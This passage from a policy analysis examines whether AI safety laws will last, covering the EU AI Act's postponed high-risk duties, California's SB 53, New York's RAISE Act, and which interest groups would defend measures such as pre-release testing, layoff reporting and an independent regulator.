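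Rules against catastrophe have almost the opposite structure. Developers pay for the tests now, and the public benefits if the tests prevent a disaster. But nobody can see a disaster that didn't happen, so people may conclude that effective tests were unnecessary.

A safety law could still create defenders if it gave somebody money or power. If it required audits, for example, auditing firms would earn money from the law and would probably lobby to keep it. They would be bootleggers in Yandle's sense, and their support might outlast the public's fear. They might also lobby for audits that are easy to sell and easy to pass. Pierson notes a similar danger, that regulators can come to depend on information and skilled staff that the regulated industry controls.

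These effects are not automatic. Pierson warned that his examples were illustrative and that nobody yet knew how common such effects were. Twenty years later, Patashnik and Zelizer still thought researchers had paid too little attention to how fragile existing policies are. They cite Eric Schickler's observation that reforms are often "common carriers" for several interests with conflicting aims. Groups that lose the main vote can also get some of what they want written into the law, and so affect how it works later.

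### Europe postpones its main AI duties

The European Union's AI Act is the largest test so far. It became law in August 2024 and was to apply in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring and most uses of emotion recognition at work, applied from February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August, with extra safety duties for the most capable models. Rules requiring developers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible were due in August 2026. These systems include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place.

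An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due, and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new date as December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery and medical devices, it gives August 2, 2028, a delay of a year.

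Business had pressed for the delay for at least a year. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause. That September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's weak competitiveness, called for a pause in the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were better understood. The European Commission proposed the delay in November. More than 100 civil society organizations and trade unions objected to the wider package of digital changes, which they saw as a retreat from people's rights.

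The Commission's main argument was that the European bodies writing technical standards for the AI Act were late. The Act states the high-risk duties in broad terms and relies on these standards to explain how a company can meet them. The delay is a real problem, since a company can't easily comply with a standard that doesn't exist. It also fits the claim that laws are vulnerable where they leave the details for later, because every missed deadline gives opponents another chance to change the law.

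Expecting a delay can help bring it about. According to the Grantome summary, companies that think a law will soon change have reason not to invest in complying with it. They can then truthfully say that they are not ready. The high-risk duties also lacked both kinds of defender that feedback creates. Before the deadline, few companies had spent the millions on compliance that might have made them resent a delay that helped less diligent rivals. No job applicant had yet used the new protections either, so no beneficiaries could protest as older people do when a government threatens Medicare.

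Public opinion did not protect them. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, conducted the month after the Commission proposed the delay, Germans had among the strongest preferences for safety over innovation.

The same amendment left other parts of the Act in place, including the duties for developers of general-purpose models. It also banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people, and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. This ban was not in the European Commission's original proposal. Legislators added it in 2026, after users of the social network X had prompted its chatbot, Grok, to undress photographs of women and children. The Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026) announced that the ban had taken effect.

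The single amendment therefore affected the groups behind the Act very differently. Workers and people whom biased software might reject have to wait for their protection. People worried about the most powerful models kept their existing provisions, and campaigners against sexual images gained a new ban. Skeptics of mixed coalitions predict this pattern, in which opponents weaken one part of a law without having to fight over the rest.

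The Vogel example helps explain why it was the high-risk duties that suffered. They affect banks, hospitals, manufacturers and employers, so many industries had a reason to object. The duties for the most capable models affect only a handful of companies, and almost no company wants to defend nudification apps in public. The number and strength of a measure's opponents seem to have mattered at least as much as the number of motives for supporting it.

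A delay with a fixed end date is far from repeal. If the high-risk duties start to apply in December 2027, the Act will look durable despite a difficult start. A second delay would be much stronger evidence than the first that the Act is losing its substance.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 became law without the most contested parts of SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after the veto, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require developers to be able to shut their models down. Large frontier developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

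SB 53 also offers something to people with other motives. It protects employees who report dangers, and it sets out plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers who can't afford to rent one from a large company. The cluster depends on funding from the legislature, so legislators could drop it without repealing any of the law by leaving it out of the budget.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The final law kept a 72-hour deadline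 for reporting incidents, shorter than SB 53's, and added an office to oversee developers. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

New York thus weakened the RAISE Act by copying California's law. Developers had reason to prefer this, because a company that has written a safety plan for California would rather send New York the same plan than write another. Companies could recommend California's law as a milder alternative, and a cautious governor could cite it as a precedent. This policy feedback made a modest standard more secure, but it also made a strong one harder to pass.

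Legislators have continued to copy SB 53, and not all the later versions are weaker. Illinois added outside audits. The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft whose preemption terms safety groups rejected, used SB 53's revenue threshold, definition of catastrophic risk and reporting deadlines, and also added audits. Legislators tend to reuse text that companies already follow, so SB 53 has influenced legislation well beyond California.

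Congress can also threaten a state law by copying it, because the federal version can override the state's, as the June draft would have done for a time. If Congress later weakened its version but kept the override, the country could end up with less regulation than before.

These laws are too new to be good evidence of durability. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. So far, their stronger provisions were dropped before they applied to anyone, as was the EU's timetable, while the reporting duties that companies had already begun to meet have spread. Feedback theory would predict this, but it would also happen if weak rules attracted fewer opponents.

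### Who would stay to defend five measures

Groups that helped to pass a law may care about only one section of it, so the history of past laws suggests considering separately whether each measure will last. The table applies the four motives to five measures, listing the groups most likely to defend each measure and an event that could end their interest. The entries are this reference's inferences from the positions these groups have taken, and no study has tested them.

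| Measure | Fear of catastrophe | Jobs | Present harm | Dislike of AI or its owners | What could end their interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | AI safety groups | Few | Child safety groups, if tests cover chatbots | Few | Strong evidence that developers can control their models; tests that leave out children |
| Layoff reporting | Few | Unions | Few | AI Populists | Several years of reports showing few layoffs caused by AI |
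| Chatbot limits for minors | Few | Teachers' unions | Parents, state attorneys general | Religious conservatives | Companies keeping minors off companion chatbots by choice |
| Data center moratorium | Supporters of a halt | Some office workers' unions; construction unions oppose it | Residents near polluted sites | Local residents, critics of big technology companies | The developer leaving or paying all the costs; construction moving abroad |
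| Independent regulator | AI safety groups | Unions, if it covers employers | Child safety and consumer groups | Critics of the companies, if they trust it | Industry control of the regulator; years without using its powers |

A law can last without active defenders. Few carmakers would now spend money to remove the seat belt requirement, because they already design their cars around it. Chatbot limits for minors could last in the same way. Once companies have built a separate version for teenagers, repeal would save them little and bring bad publicity, so the law could survive even if parents lost interest.

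Layoff reporting is cheap, so companies may not try very hard to repeal it. It also produces new figures every quarter, which give unions fresh evidence for stronger laws if they are high. If they are low, the unions lose an argument, but the law still costs almost nothing to keep. The bigger danger is probably that employers will report so carelessly that people stop reading the results.

Apart from the regulator, a data center moratorium has the widest range of supporters of the five policies, but it may be the least durable. Each month it costs construction workers and landowners money they can easily count, while many residents would lose interest once the developer left. Permanent zoning rules are more likely to last because a town can keep them without having to argue for them again.

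Support for testing before release depends most heavily on a single motive, fear of harm, which would be harder to sustain if the tests worked. Incident reports could help sustain support by showing the public what nearly went wrong. Auditing firms would have their own reasons to defend the tests, and so would developers that had already paid for them and didn't want a cheaper rival to skip them.

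People with any of the four motives could defend an independent regulator, but each group would want it to do different work. A regulator with a small budget might satisfy the AI safety groups by testing frontier models but disappoint the unions by ignoring employers, or the reverse. The Swedish example suggests giving each group its own way to make the regulator act. Unions could have the right to demand investigations of workplace software, and parents could have the right to file complaints that the regulator must answer by a deadline. Groups that used these rights regularly would have reason to defend the regulator's budget even in years when AI was out of the news.
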